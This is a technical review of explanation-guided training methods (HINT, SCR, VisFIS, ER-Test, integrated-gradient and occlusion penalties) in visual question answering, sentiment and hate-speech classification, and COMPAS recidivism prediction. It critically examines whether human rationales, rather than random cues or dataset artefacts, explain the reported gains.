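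In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) found that early stopping and other settings greatly affected accuracy on the yes/no and counting questions in VQA-CP. Most researchers had chosen these settings using the test questions, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. Teney and colleagues also showed that answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method can score well without the image by giving common training answers less often. One of their baselines, which picks answers at random, beat the best published results on some question types.

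The control therefore shows that a higher score on VQA-CP is not evidence that a model has learned where to look. The fall in training accuracy would be weaker evidence of poor grounding by itself. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a properly grounded model, one that bases its answers on the relevant part of the image, would improve on both training and test questions, but giving up a useful shortcut can also lower training accuracy, as with the bird backgrounds.

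Human cues did improve grounding a little, but most correct answers still lacked it, and the gain in accuracy didn't depend on it. The rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.10 for HINT with human cues, 0.05 to 0.06 with random cues, and 0.01 for the unguided model. Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often the most influential region behind a correct answer was among the three that people considered most relevant. With human cues, the share was about 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR, higher than with false cues. Guessing would give about 8% if the model has 36 regions to choose from, as in Wu and Mooney's experiments.

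Although the totals are equal, the results differ by question type. With human cues, SCR scored 2.9 points higher than with random ones on "other" questions, which have many possible answers, but 4.4 points lower on yes/no questions. The gap on "other" questions is probably due more to harm from the random cues than to benefit from the human ones, because the penalty without cues did just as well on those questions as the penalty with human cues.

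Friedrich and colleagues later raised the same doubt about CDEP by using arbitrary masks. Comparing a guided model with an unguided one can't resolve this doubt, because any disturbance that weakens the model's reliance on the shortcut looks like successful guidance.

### Four objectives that pass the control

In *VISFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) looked for a way to use human cues that would work better than random ones. Their method, Visual Feature Importance Supervision, adds four objectives to the prediction loss. Let $e$ mark the regions that people consider important and $u$ the rest. Let $x_e$ be the image with only the important regions kept and $x_u$ the image with only the unimportant ones kept, with every number in a removed region set to −1. Let $\tilde e$ be the model's attribution scores. Input gradients worked best for computing these scores.

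- **Sufficiency** is the ordinary prediction loss on $x_e$. The model should answer correctly from the important regions alone.
- **Uncertainty** is $\text{KL}\big(\text{Unif},\, f(x_u)\big)$, a measure of how far the model's predictions on $x_u$ are from giving every answer the same probability. The model should have no preferred answer when the important regions are missing.
- **Invariance** is $\lVert \tilde e_u \rVert_1$, the total size of the attribution scores on unimportant regions, after scaling the whole explanation to unit length. These scores should be zero.
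- **Alignment** rewards a high cosine similarity between $e$ and $\tilde e$, meaning that the model's scores should follow the same pattern as the human ones. (The paper prints this loss without the minus sign it needs.)

The uncertainty objective directly penalises the question shortcut. When the court and the racket are removed from the image, the model still receives the words "what sport", and the loss is high if it answers "tennis" anyway. Sufficiency and uncertainty resemble the two objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues tested against known shortcuts in 2026, while invariance and alignment are explanation penalties.

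Ying and colleagues made new training and test sets from three collections: CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes), GQA (photographs with detailed lists of the objects in them) and VQA-HAT (the questions with human attention maps). They changed the answer frequencies between training and test, but chose their settings on held-out questions that matched the training data. For VQA-HAT they tested only the "other" questions. The table gives shifted accuracy for UpDn, in per cent:

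| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

With random cues, VisFIS did worse than no guidance on all three tests, so here the improvement did come from the human information. The human cues also raised in-distribution accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points. HINT and SCR made little difference on these tests, which suggests that their large gains in 2019 were specific to VQA-CP.

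Some of the benefit still doesn't depend on people's judgement. On CLEVR-XAI, training on randomly chosen regions added 2.3 points of accuracy on shifted data, compared with 4.1 for sufficiency alone, 4.8 for alignment alone and 7.0 for all four objectives together. The gains were much smaller with LXMERT, a stronger model. VisFIS raised its accuracy from 73.8% to 74.8%, and HINT raised it to 74.6%.

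### When a plausible explanation predicts a correct answer

Comparing whole models, Ying and colleagues found little support for earlier researchers' assumption that guidance raises accuracy by making explanations more plausible. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the average plausibility of its explanations was only 0.14. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised accuracy but lowered average plausibility from 28.8 to 22.7 (measured as a rank correlation multiplied by 100).

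They then used erasure tests to sort the explanations for about four million individual answers by faithfulness. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, plausibility made almost no difference.

For example, one model wrongly called a picture of food "hot dog". Its explanation matched the human one well but was among the least faithful.

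Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is a correlation. Easy questions might produce both correct answers and clear explanations, without one causing the other. The team also tested whether measures such as accuracy on the important regions alone could predict how well a model would do on shifted data. In-distribution accuracy correlated with accuracy on shifted data at 0.86, and adding these measures did not improve the prediction.

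### Cues for objects the model cannot see

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that all of these comparisons used poor data. The model receives only the object detector's output, not the photograph. If the detector misses a cow or mistakes it for a horse, guidance cannot teach the model to find the cow. In their GQA experiments, the detector's output contained everything needed for only 30% of the training questions and about 26% of the test questions.

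The cues were also inaccurate. The usual method marks a detected object as relevant if its box overlaps the right place in the photograph, however the detector labels it. This marked an average of 5.4 objects per question. When Reich and Schultz also required the name and attributes to match, the average fell to 2.6. More than half of the "human" cues therefore marked the wrong thing, so they differ less from random cues than they seem to.

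To correct this, Reich and Schultz described each object by its name, attributes and position, and added missing or misidentified objects to the training data from GQA's annotations. They left the test data as the detector produced them, but also reported results on the test questions for which nothing was missing. The table gives shifted accuracy on those questions, in per cent:

| Training | Usual training data and cues | Corrected training data and cues |
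|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| Attention supervision | 55.3 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 68.8 |

Only VisFIS helped noticeably with the usual data, but once the data was corrected, every method beat the unguided model by 1.6 to 6.3 points. That included supervising attention weights, which Selvaraju and colleagues had found useless. Correcting the data improved the unguided model by 6.6 points, slightly more than VisFIS added on top of that.

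Reich and Schultz do not repeat the random-cue control on the corrected data. Their nearest comparison, also on that data, is between accurate cues and looser, overlap-based ones. VisFIS scored 2.4 points higher with the accurate cues and attention supervision 2.2 points higher, but HINT gained only 0.7 and SCR only 0.4. VisFIS and attention supervision therefore seem to use the content of the cues, but this is less clear for HINT and SCR.

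The benefit did not hold for every method and dataset. With LXMERT and corrected data, VisFIS still added 2.8 points, but SCR added almost nothing and HINT lowered accuracy. On VQA-HAT there was no consistent improvement, perhaps because its annotations are sparser and its questions often need common sense. The correction also requires knowing which objects matter for every training question, so it is mainly useful for studying these methods.

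Reich and Schultz (2024) also question the tests in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*. They argue that in a good test of grounding, a model cannot answer correctly without using the relevant objects. By their figures, between 64% and 78% of two unguided models' correct answers were badly grounded on four tests with shifted answer frequencies, including VQA-CP. A method could therefore improve either grounding or accuracy on these tests without improving the other.

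### Explanations of newer models

The random-cue control dates from 2020 and used models that are small by current standards. *GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, June 2026) tests the related question of whether explanations of models that combine images and text can reveal a shortcut at all. It uses generated grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many red squares are to the left of a blue circle. In one dataset, some red squares are not to the left of the circle, so a model has to work out the positions. In the other, all of them are, so a model can just count the red squares.

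Belsare and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, one on each dataset, so that one used the positions and the other used the shortcut. A faithful explanation method should give different explanations for the two models, but the explanations from widely used methods did not distinguish them. They did not compare human guidance with random guidance, so their study does not show whether the 2020 result holds for newer models. But if an explanation looks the same whether or not the model uses the shortcut, penalising that explanation cannot favour the right model.

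## Text classifiers taught which words matter

In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues used highlighted phrases to make altered copies of film reviews. Later methods compare such highlights directly with a neural network's attribution scores.

Suppose an annotator labels the sentence "Nolan is a great director" as positive and highlights "great". The rationale becomes a row of ones and zeros, and the model's attribution scores (invented here) form a second row:

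| | Nolan | is | a | great | director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model's score | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The director's name has the highest score, perhaps because most of the training reviews of his films were positive. The simplest explanation loss is the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the two rows:

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.80 + 0.30}{5} = 0.32$$

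If the scores shifted to 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.70 and 0.10, the explanation loss would fall to 0.12. Unlike the penalty on the grey squares, this loss rewards a high score in the right place as well as penalising high scores elsewhere.

### Six losses and three attribution methods

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared many versions of this loss on two tasks. For sentiment analysis, it trained models on SST, a set of short film-review snippets, and also tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews ("Movies"). For natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it trained models on e-SNLI and also tested them on another dataset, MNLI.

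The model was BigBird-Base, a transformer that can process long texts. Each layer of a transformer updates the representation of every word by mixing in information from other words, in proportions set by attention weights. Of the three attribution methods, one used the last layer's attention weights as the scores, another multiplied each input by its gradient, and the third, UNIREX, trained a model to produce the scores.

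The sentence about Nolan shows how the six forms of loss differ:

- **Mean absolute error** is 0.32.
- **Mean squared error** squares each gap before averaging, which gives 0.18.
- **Huber loss** switches from squared to absolute error when the gaps are large. Scores between 0 and 1 never reach the switching point, so it is just half the squared error, 0.09.
- **Binary cross-entropy** and **KL divergence** have the same value for yes-or-no marks in the formulas the paper gives, $-\tfrac{1}{5}\log 0.20 = 0.32$. (Their results differ, so the code presumably does too.)
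- **Order loss** only requires highlighted words to score higher than the rest. Here it is $(0.20/0.40 - 1)^2 = 0.25$, and it would be zero as soon as "great" had the top score.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over three training runs. The figures are percentages, giving accuracy for the reviews and F1 for the last two columns. SST and e-SNLI are the in-distribution tests.

| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
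|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| UNIREX, absolute error | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 73.3 | 44.2 |

Guidance made almost no difference on new SST reviews, but it often helped on the other collections. The best loss depended on the task. With input × gradient, order loss gave the highest score on MNLI and the lowest on the long film reviews. Testing only on SST reviews would not have revealed this, because all the losses scored about the same there.

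The largest gains are also the least certain. On the long film reviews, the unguided model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, more than the gain from guidance.

Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people edit a test example slightly so that its label changes, for example by replacing "great" with "awful". A model passes only if it gets the original and every edited version right. On IMDb film reviews, the pass rate rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with input × gradient and absolute error. On natural language inference, it hardly changed, going from 16.8% to 17.5%.

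### Word lists and small budgets

Highlighting every review takes a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues also tried creating rationales by marking words from two published sentiment lists wherever they appeared. With input × gradient and absolute error, this gave 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on the long film reviews, almost the same as with rationales for individual examples.

The evidence about word lists on contrast sets is inconsistent. The conference version of *ER-TEST* says they do worse than individual rationales, but in the tables of a revised version they often do better. Both versions report that word lists do worse on functional tests, which use sentences written from templates to check particular skills, such as handling negation or typing errors.

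Marking fewer examples sometimes worked too. When the researchers marked only 5% of the training reviews, about 350, accuracy on the long film reviews reached 96.5%. They picked the reviews where the unguided model's highest attribution score was lowest, roughly those in which no word stood out. Marking 5% at random gave 92.4%, and marking 50% at random gave only 89.8%, no better than marking none. Marking more reviews should not make guidance less useful, so some of these differences are probably noise. On the functional tests, guidance helped only when every example had a rationale.

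To compare the value of highlighting and labelling, Joshi and colleagues timed 178 paid online workers. Labelling a review took 141 seconds on average, highlighting words in a review that already had a label took 110, and doing both took 263. They report that, with 1,000 labelled reviews to start from, 30 minutes of highlighting improved accuracy on the other collections about as much as 24 hours of labelling.

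This apparently enormous saving comes from comparing two small effects. Thirty minutes is enough to highlight only 16 reviews, while 24 hours is enough to add 615 new labels, and labels alone needed at least 24 hours to produce a noticeable gain. On the contrast sets, the pass rate was 71.8% with no extra work, 72.2% after 30 minutes of highlighting and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling. With 48 hours, labels alone reached 77.1%, and labels with highlights reached 78.7%.

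### Checking the words with other attribution methods

ER-Test measured accuracy, and the usual explanation for the gains it found is that guided models rely more on the words people highlight. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) tested this explanation. If a model really relies more on a word such as "great", different attribution methods should all show it. If only the method used in the training loss shows it, the model may have learned to score well on that method without changing which words it relies on.

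A made-up two-layer transformer shows how this can happen. It predicts from a special token at the start of the sentence. In the lower layer, the position of "great" takes in information from "Nolan". In the top layer, the start token attends only to the position of "great". Top-layer attention therefore gives "great" a score of 1 and every other word 0, which matches the human marks exactly, so the explanation loss is zero. But the representation at the position of "great" also contains information about "Nolan".

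Attention rollout is a method that follows attention through all the layers. For each layer's table of attention weights $A$, it calculates

$$\tilde A = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

where the identity matrix $I$ accounts for the information each position keeps from the layer below. It then multiplies these tables together. In the example, rollout gives "great" and "Nolan" a quarter each, and the start token keeps the remaining half. A loss based on rollout would penalise the score for "Nolan".

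Ferreira and colleagues trained the same kind of model as ER-Test on 6,920 SST reviews, using mean absolute error and 15 training runs for each method. They guided it with top-layer attention, rollout or input × gradient. They then examined the trained models with all three methods and two others, ALTI and DecompX, which account for more of the transformer's calculations and did better on erasure tests of faithfulness.

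The measure of plausibility is AUC, which here is the chance (in per cent) that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one, so guessing would give 50. The table's middle columns give this figure on SST for each attribution method. The last column gives the average F1 on four other review collections (Movies, Yelp, IMDb and Amazon).

| Guided by | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1 elsewhere |
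|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Attention, loss capped | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Rollout, loss capped | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| Input × gradient, loss capped | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

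Guiding attention more than doubled the plausibility of the attention scores, but the plausibility of the other methods' explanations hardly changed, apart from a small rise for ALTI. Someone looking at the attention map would think the model had started to use the right words, and would probably be wrong. Guiding rollout or input × gradient in the usual way had very little effect, even when Ferreira and colleagues measured it with the same method they had guided.

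One reason is that the two parts of the loss conflict. The researchers chose values of λ based on the prediction loss, which left the explanation loss for rollout at 0.064, twice the 0.032 they reached by training on the explanation loss alone. Raising λ lowered the explanation loss but made the predictions worse.

To see what happens when the explanations have to match, they replaced the weighted sum with a cap:

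$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}(\theta) \le b$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss they had reached. With rollout or input × gradient, every attribution method now scored the highlighted words higher, which is good evidence that the models relied on them more. But F1 fell from 94.4 to between 91 and 92 on SST, and by more on some other collections. With input × gradient, it fell from 91.0 to 75.8 on the long film reviews. Capping the loss for attention still changed little except the attention scores and, to some extent, ALTI.

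The models that did better on other collections relied on nearly the same words as before, while those whose reliance had shifted did worse. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that researchers had overstated the link between guidance and reliance on plausible words, and that greater reliance on such words does not seem to explain the gains. The gains were also smaller than in ER-Test. Attention guidance raised F1 on the long film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer runs turned out badly. Similarly, the random cues in visual question answering raised accuracy without making a model rely on the right part of the image.

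Relying somewhat more on highlighted words might still help. The cap forced the models close to extreme reliance, and the usual training barely changed their reliance, so the study provides little evidence about the levels in between. Reliance was also measured with attribution methods, which can be wrong, although their agreement makes the evidence more convincing. The tests covered only one model and one task.

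Researchers still guide attention. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) re-implements two methods that do this for hate-speech detection, and describes attention as a practical and widely used proxy for a model's explanation of itself. Both methods take their scores from particular layers, so the same test would be worth repeating on them with other attribution methods.

### Does the rationale contain enough information?

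Perhaps guidance disappoints because some rationales don't contain enough information to determine the label. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) found that rationales vary in how sufficient they are, and that training a model to predict them as accurately as possible doesn't necessarily maximise its accuracy on the task. Methods based on these findings improved results on three datasets, including a 3% gain in accuracy on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test.

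Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether a standard measure of sufficiency predicts when guidance will help. The measure compares the model's confidence in the correct label on the whole text $x$ with its confidence on the rationale $r$ alone:

$$\text{suff}(x) = f(x)_y - f(r)_y$$

where $f(\cdot)_y$ is the probability of the correct label. Zero means that the rationale alone gives the same confidence as the whole text, and a high value means that the other words matter too, so a *lower* score indicates a more sufficient rationale. In one SST review, the rationale is "the greatest family-oriented". The model was more confident that these words were positive than that the whole review was, so the score is negative. If the two probabilities were 0.90 for the review and 0.97 for the rationale, for example, the score would be −0.07.

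Kamp and colleagues turned six datasets into 14 versions of tasks such as recognising sentiment, hate speech and arguments. They trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo), with and without a loss on attention in the last layer.

The average F1 over three runs improved in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as expected by chance. Only ten of these improvements passed the researchers' test of consistency, which is itself unreliable with so few runs, and five of those ten were for BERT. The best result was for BERT at recognising arguments about topics missing from its training data. Its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

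Sufficiency did not predict these gains well. BERT tended to gain more on datasets with more sufficient rationales, but the correlation was −0.49 over only six datasets and was not significant. The correlation was weaker or absent for the other models.

For individual examples, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they expected. They compared the 10% of examples with the highest scores, where the rationale was least sufficient, with the 10% with the lowest. On the task where guidance had helped BERT most, the guided model's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the high-scoring examples than on the low-scoring ones. They take this to mean that the measure captures how the rationale interacts with the rest of the text, and they rename it "contextual impact".

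Part of this pattern follows from the formula. With two classes, a score can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the whole text, which means its prediction is right. A score below −0.5 likewise means the prediction is wrong. The measure therefore partly reflects whether the unguided model already gets the example right, which makes it a poor way to choose rationales for training. The score also depends on how a model processes ungrammatical fragments such as "the greatest family-oriented", and average scores differed between models on the same data.

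For someone collecting rationales, a more useful comparison comes from the hate-speech dataset, where several people marked the same posts. Keeping every word that anyone marked, rather than only those that everyone marked, made the rationales more sufficient, and guidance mostly worked better with them. An annotator who marks only the most obviously abusive word may leave out the words that make it abusive in context.

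### When the marked part is enough by design

*Machine Learning from Explanations* assumes that the marked features are sufficient. Its experiments use images, but they show what such an explanation can add when there are few examples. In one task, the model must distinguish indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks, which look almost identical except for the size of their beaks, so the explanation marks the beak.

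The method alternates between ordinary training on the labels and a second step that uses a copy of the image showing only the marked region. The second step adjusts a small extra layer so that the features it produces from the whole image resemble those it produces from the marked region. The rest of the network stays unchanged during this step, because the gradients of the two losses might otherwise conflict.

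In a simple artificial task, foxes have triangular heads and cats have round ones. The researchers trained 30 networks on 50 images, then tested them on plain triangles and circles, which a network can tell apart only if it has learned head shape. Average accuracy was 58.7% without explanations, 61.6% with Ross's gradient penalty and 77.2% with the new method. Networks trained on 50 images with explanations also agreed with one another on 93% of the fox and cat test images, compared with 56% for networks trained on labels alone.

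The method also helped when one class was rare. When networks were trained on 50 images of upward and downward triangles in a ratio of one to nine, explanations raised their accuracy on pentagons that followed the same rule from 57.3% to 79.9%. Explaining only the five images in the rare class gave 61.8%. The advantage disappeared with more data. With 1,000 unbalanced images of foxes and cats, the networks did slightly better without explanations.

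The researchers estimate that their method needs at most a third as many images to reach the same accuracy. But they put the cost of a label at 1.2 cents and a marked box at 3.6 cents, so an image with an explanation costs three or four times as much as one with only a label. At that price, using a third as many images would at best break even, but the tenfold reduction they report for some very small datasets would save money.

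### Sufficient or only agreeable

In the sentence "Nolan is not a great director", a list of sentiment words marks "great". Most readers would agree that the word is relevant to the sentiment, but on its own it suggests a positive label when the correct one is negative. An explanation loss that uses this mark therefore rewards the model for concentrating on the one word that would lead it to the wrong answer. Marking "not" and "great" together gives the model enough information to choose the correct label. This may partly explain why word lists did worse than individual rationales on ER-Test's functional tests.

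Sufficiency alone is not enough either. If every training review that mentions Nolan is positive, his name is sufficient to predict the label in those reviews, but no reader would accept it as a reason. A useful rationale must be sufficient to predict the label and also be one that people accept as a reason. An annotator can judge whether the reason is acceptable while highlighting. A second person could check sufficiency by guessing the label from the highlighted words alone, which avoids the problems of using a model's confidence.

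Agreement between a model's attention and people's highlights is also weak evidence that the model learned from the highlights. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) compared classifiers trained on medical reports and human rationales with classifiers trained on additional labelled reports instead of rationales. For one of the two kinds of attention tested, the attention of classifiers trained on the extra reports overlapped with the human rationales to a similarly high degree.

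Highlighted words are not enough to explain some labels. A comment is harmless because nothing in it is abusive, and an annotator cannot highlight the absence of abuse. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) therefore applies its explanation loss only to comments labelled offensive or hateful in which annotators have marked the abusive words. For harmless comments, the model learns only from the label.

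## Group terms in hate-speech detection and race in recidivism prediction

People can also list words, such as the names of social groups, that should not raise a comment's toxicity score. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a classifier that gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%.

Most of this comes from the training data. People insult some groups far more often than others, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in abusive comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, showed that such imbalances produce biased classifiers. Suppose 60 of the 100 training comments containing "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% of all comments. "I am gay" has no other informative words, so a classifier that fits the data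 will give it a probability near 60% of being toxic.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists other possible causes, including the labellers' biases and the way researchers choose comments to label. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) explains that this choice is hard to get right because hate speech is rare, so researchers have to search for keywords or collect posts from sites where it is common.

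A group name is harder to handle as a disfavoured feature than a grey square or a sticking plaster, because it is often part of what makes a comment hateful. The classifier should be able to use the name together with the words around it, but should not label a comment toxic because of the name alone.

### Pushing the scores of group names to zero

Liu and Avci penalised integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative input $x'$ to the real input $x$. The score for feature $i$ is

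$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the bird classifier with the score $6\min(2s,1) + 0.5b - 3$, the ordinary gradient missed the photographer's signature. On the path from $s = b = 0$ to $s = b = 1$, the signature's gradient is 12 for the first half and zero for the second, so integrated gradients assign 6 to the signature and 0.5 to the bird. These add up to the full rise in the classifier's score, from −3 to 3.5.

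The explanation penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$$

where the target $t_i$ is zero for every group name. Other words incur no penalty.

The data were comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, about 96,000 of them for training, of which 9.7% were toxic. Liu and Avci compared their penalty with a simple alternative that replaces every group name with the same placeholder. They also tested the classifiers on sentences made from templates, such as "I am ___" (harmless) and "I hate ___" (toxic), with different group names in the blank. The figures are averages over five runs:

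| Test | Unguided | Penalty | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all comments | 95.5% | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| F1, all comments | 0.728 | 0.752 | 0.607 |
| Accuracy, comments with a group name | 93.1% | 93.4% | 91.0% |
| False alarms, comments with a group name | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Missed toxic comments, among those with a group name | 5.7% | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| AUC, templates | 0.885 | 0.952 | 0.930 |
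| False-positive inequality, templates | 2.77 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

False alarms and misses are shares of all comments that contain a group name. The last row is the sum of the differences between each name's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

On the templates, the penalty almost eliminated the inequality between group names. "I am gay" and "I am straight" both ended up with a probability of about 14%. Replacing the names necessarily removes the inequality, because it makes all the sentences from one template identical. The penalty helped much less on real comments, with about three fewer false alarms per thousand comments containing a group name.

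Liu and Avci suggest that replacing group names with a placeholder lowered accuracy on real comments because it removes useful information. That is plausible, but the replacement changes only comments that contain a group name, and accuracy fell nearly as much on all comments (1.6 points) as on comments with one (2.1 points). Some of the loss may therefore come from how that classifier was trained.

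The penalty may also be closer to deleting group terms than it appears. The network represents each word as a list of numbers. When it was trained without the penalty, the words with lists closest to that of "gay" were mostly swear words. With the penalty, the closest was the meaningless token used to pad short comments. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores a group name even when someone uses it as an insult.

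### Leaving the context alone

Kennedy and colleagues wanted to discourage the use of a group name alone without discouraging its use in combination with other words. They used Sampling and Occlusion, a perturbation method that gives a word $w$ the importance

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\delta}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big]$$

Here $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "non-hate", and $x \setminus w$ is the text with the word $w$ masked. A language model rewrites the nearby words $x_\delta$ several times, and the method averages the effect of masking over these versions. The training loss adds $\alpha\,\phi(w)^2$ for every group name in the text, where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight.

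Averaging lets the penalty discourage reliance on group names alone while barely penalising their combination with insults. As an invented example, suppose a classifier adds 2 to its score for any group name, and another 3 if an insulting word stands next to it. In a hateful sentence, masking the name lowers the score by 5. If one in ten of the rewritten versions has an insulting word next to the name, the average drop is only 2.3. Once the classifier stops adding 2 for the name itself, the average falls to 0.3 and its square to 0.09, so almost no penalty remains on the insulting combination. Without averaging, the drop would still be 3 and its square 9, which would push the classifier to ignore the combination too. CDEP used a similar idea on the coloured digits, where it penalised single pixels but not groups of them.

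The researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and separately on about 8,000 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They took 25 group terms for Gab and 10 for Stormfront from the most heavily weighted words in simple linear classifiers. To measure false alarms, they collected New York Times articles containing these terms and assumed that the articles contained no hate speech outside quotations.

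The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent. "False alarms" is the share of newspaper articles that the classifier called hateful.

| Training | Gab F1 | Gab recall | False alarms after Gab | Stormfront F1 | False alarms after Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 67.9 | 66.8 | 22.2 | 55.4 | 7.7 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 60.1 | 10.2 | 54.6 | 7.5 |
| Penalty without averaging | 64.1 | 69.7 | 10.6 | 53.8 | 4.6 |
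| Penalty with averaging, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 16.8 | 55.6 | 6.1 |
| Penalty with averaging, α = 1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 55.0 | 4.6 |

The comparison with deletion is clearest on Gab. With α = 1, the penalty cut false alarms by about as much as deleting the names did, but the classifier found 69.4% of the hateful posts, compared with 60.1% after deletion. That is about 35 more of the 372 hateful posts in the test set. The Gab results are better evidence for a penalty than the Wikipedia results because deletion had a real chance of matching the penalty on Gab.

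Kennedy and colleagues say the method reduces false alarms while maintaining or improving performance on hate speech. On Gab, no single setting fully achieved both. The weaker penalty raised F1 slightly but left a false-alarm rate of 16.8%, while the stronger one cut false alarms by more than half but lowered F1 by about a point. Both changes in F1 are within the variation between runs.

After the penalty, "muslim" dropped 1,855 places in a ranking of words by importance, while "infection" and "poisoned" rose. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context. But "stayed" also rose, by 5,606 places, and the ranking uses the same explanation method as the penalty. The newspaper articles are therefore better evidence.

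Training with the penalty and averaging took about four times as long as training an unguided classifier. Training with Liu and Avci's penalty took 30 times as long as the unguided classifier, or six times with a coarser approximation of the integral.

A classifier can raise fewer false alarms overall and still treat groups unequally. Kennedy and colleagues combine the results for all the group names into one figure, which could improve even if the classifier still flagged articles about one group more often than articles about another.

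### Race in the COMPAS data

Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on a fairness problem in which they trained the network to rely *more* on the sensitive feature. They used the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica analysed in 2016 and which records whether criminal defendants committed another crime within two years. The features include age, sex, race, previous felonies and the type of crime. They included only Black and white defendants and used a small network with two hidden layers of five units.

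They measured the share of people who did not reoffend whom the network nevertheless classed as future offenders. They call this the wrongful-conviction rate, though it is really the false-positive rate of a prediction. The figures are averages over five runs, with the spread between runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Rate, Black defendants | Rate, white defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 67.8 ± 1.0% | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.25 |
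| Race hidden | 68.5 ± 0.3% | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.21 |
| CDEP, rewarded for using race and its interactions | 68.8 ± 0.3% | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.19 |

Using race more could reduce a racial gap because a feature such as age can mean different things for the two groups, and a network that knows a defendant's race can adjust for this.

The evidence that it did so is weak. If the two rates vary independently between runs, the spread of the gap is about 0.04 for the unguided network, 0.02 with race hidden and 0.04 with CDEP. CDEP's gap is only 0.02 smaller than the gap with race hidden, a difference well within this spread. The 0.06 difference from the unguided network is larger, but it comes from only five runs and a test set of about 500 or 600 people.

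The ratio between the rates isn't much evidence for CDEP either. Without guidance, the network wrongly flagged Black defendants 2.1 times as often as white defendants. The ratio was 1.9 with race hidden and just under 2 with CDEP.

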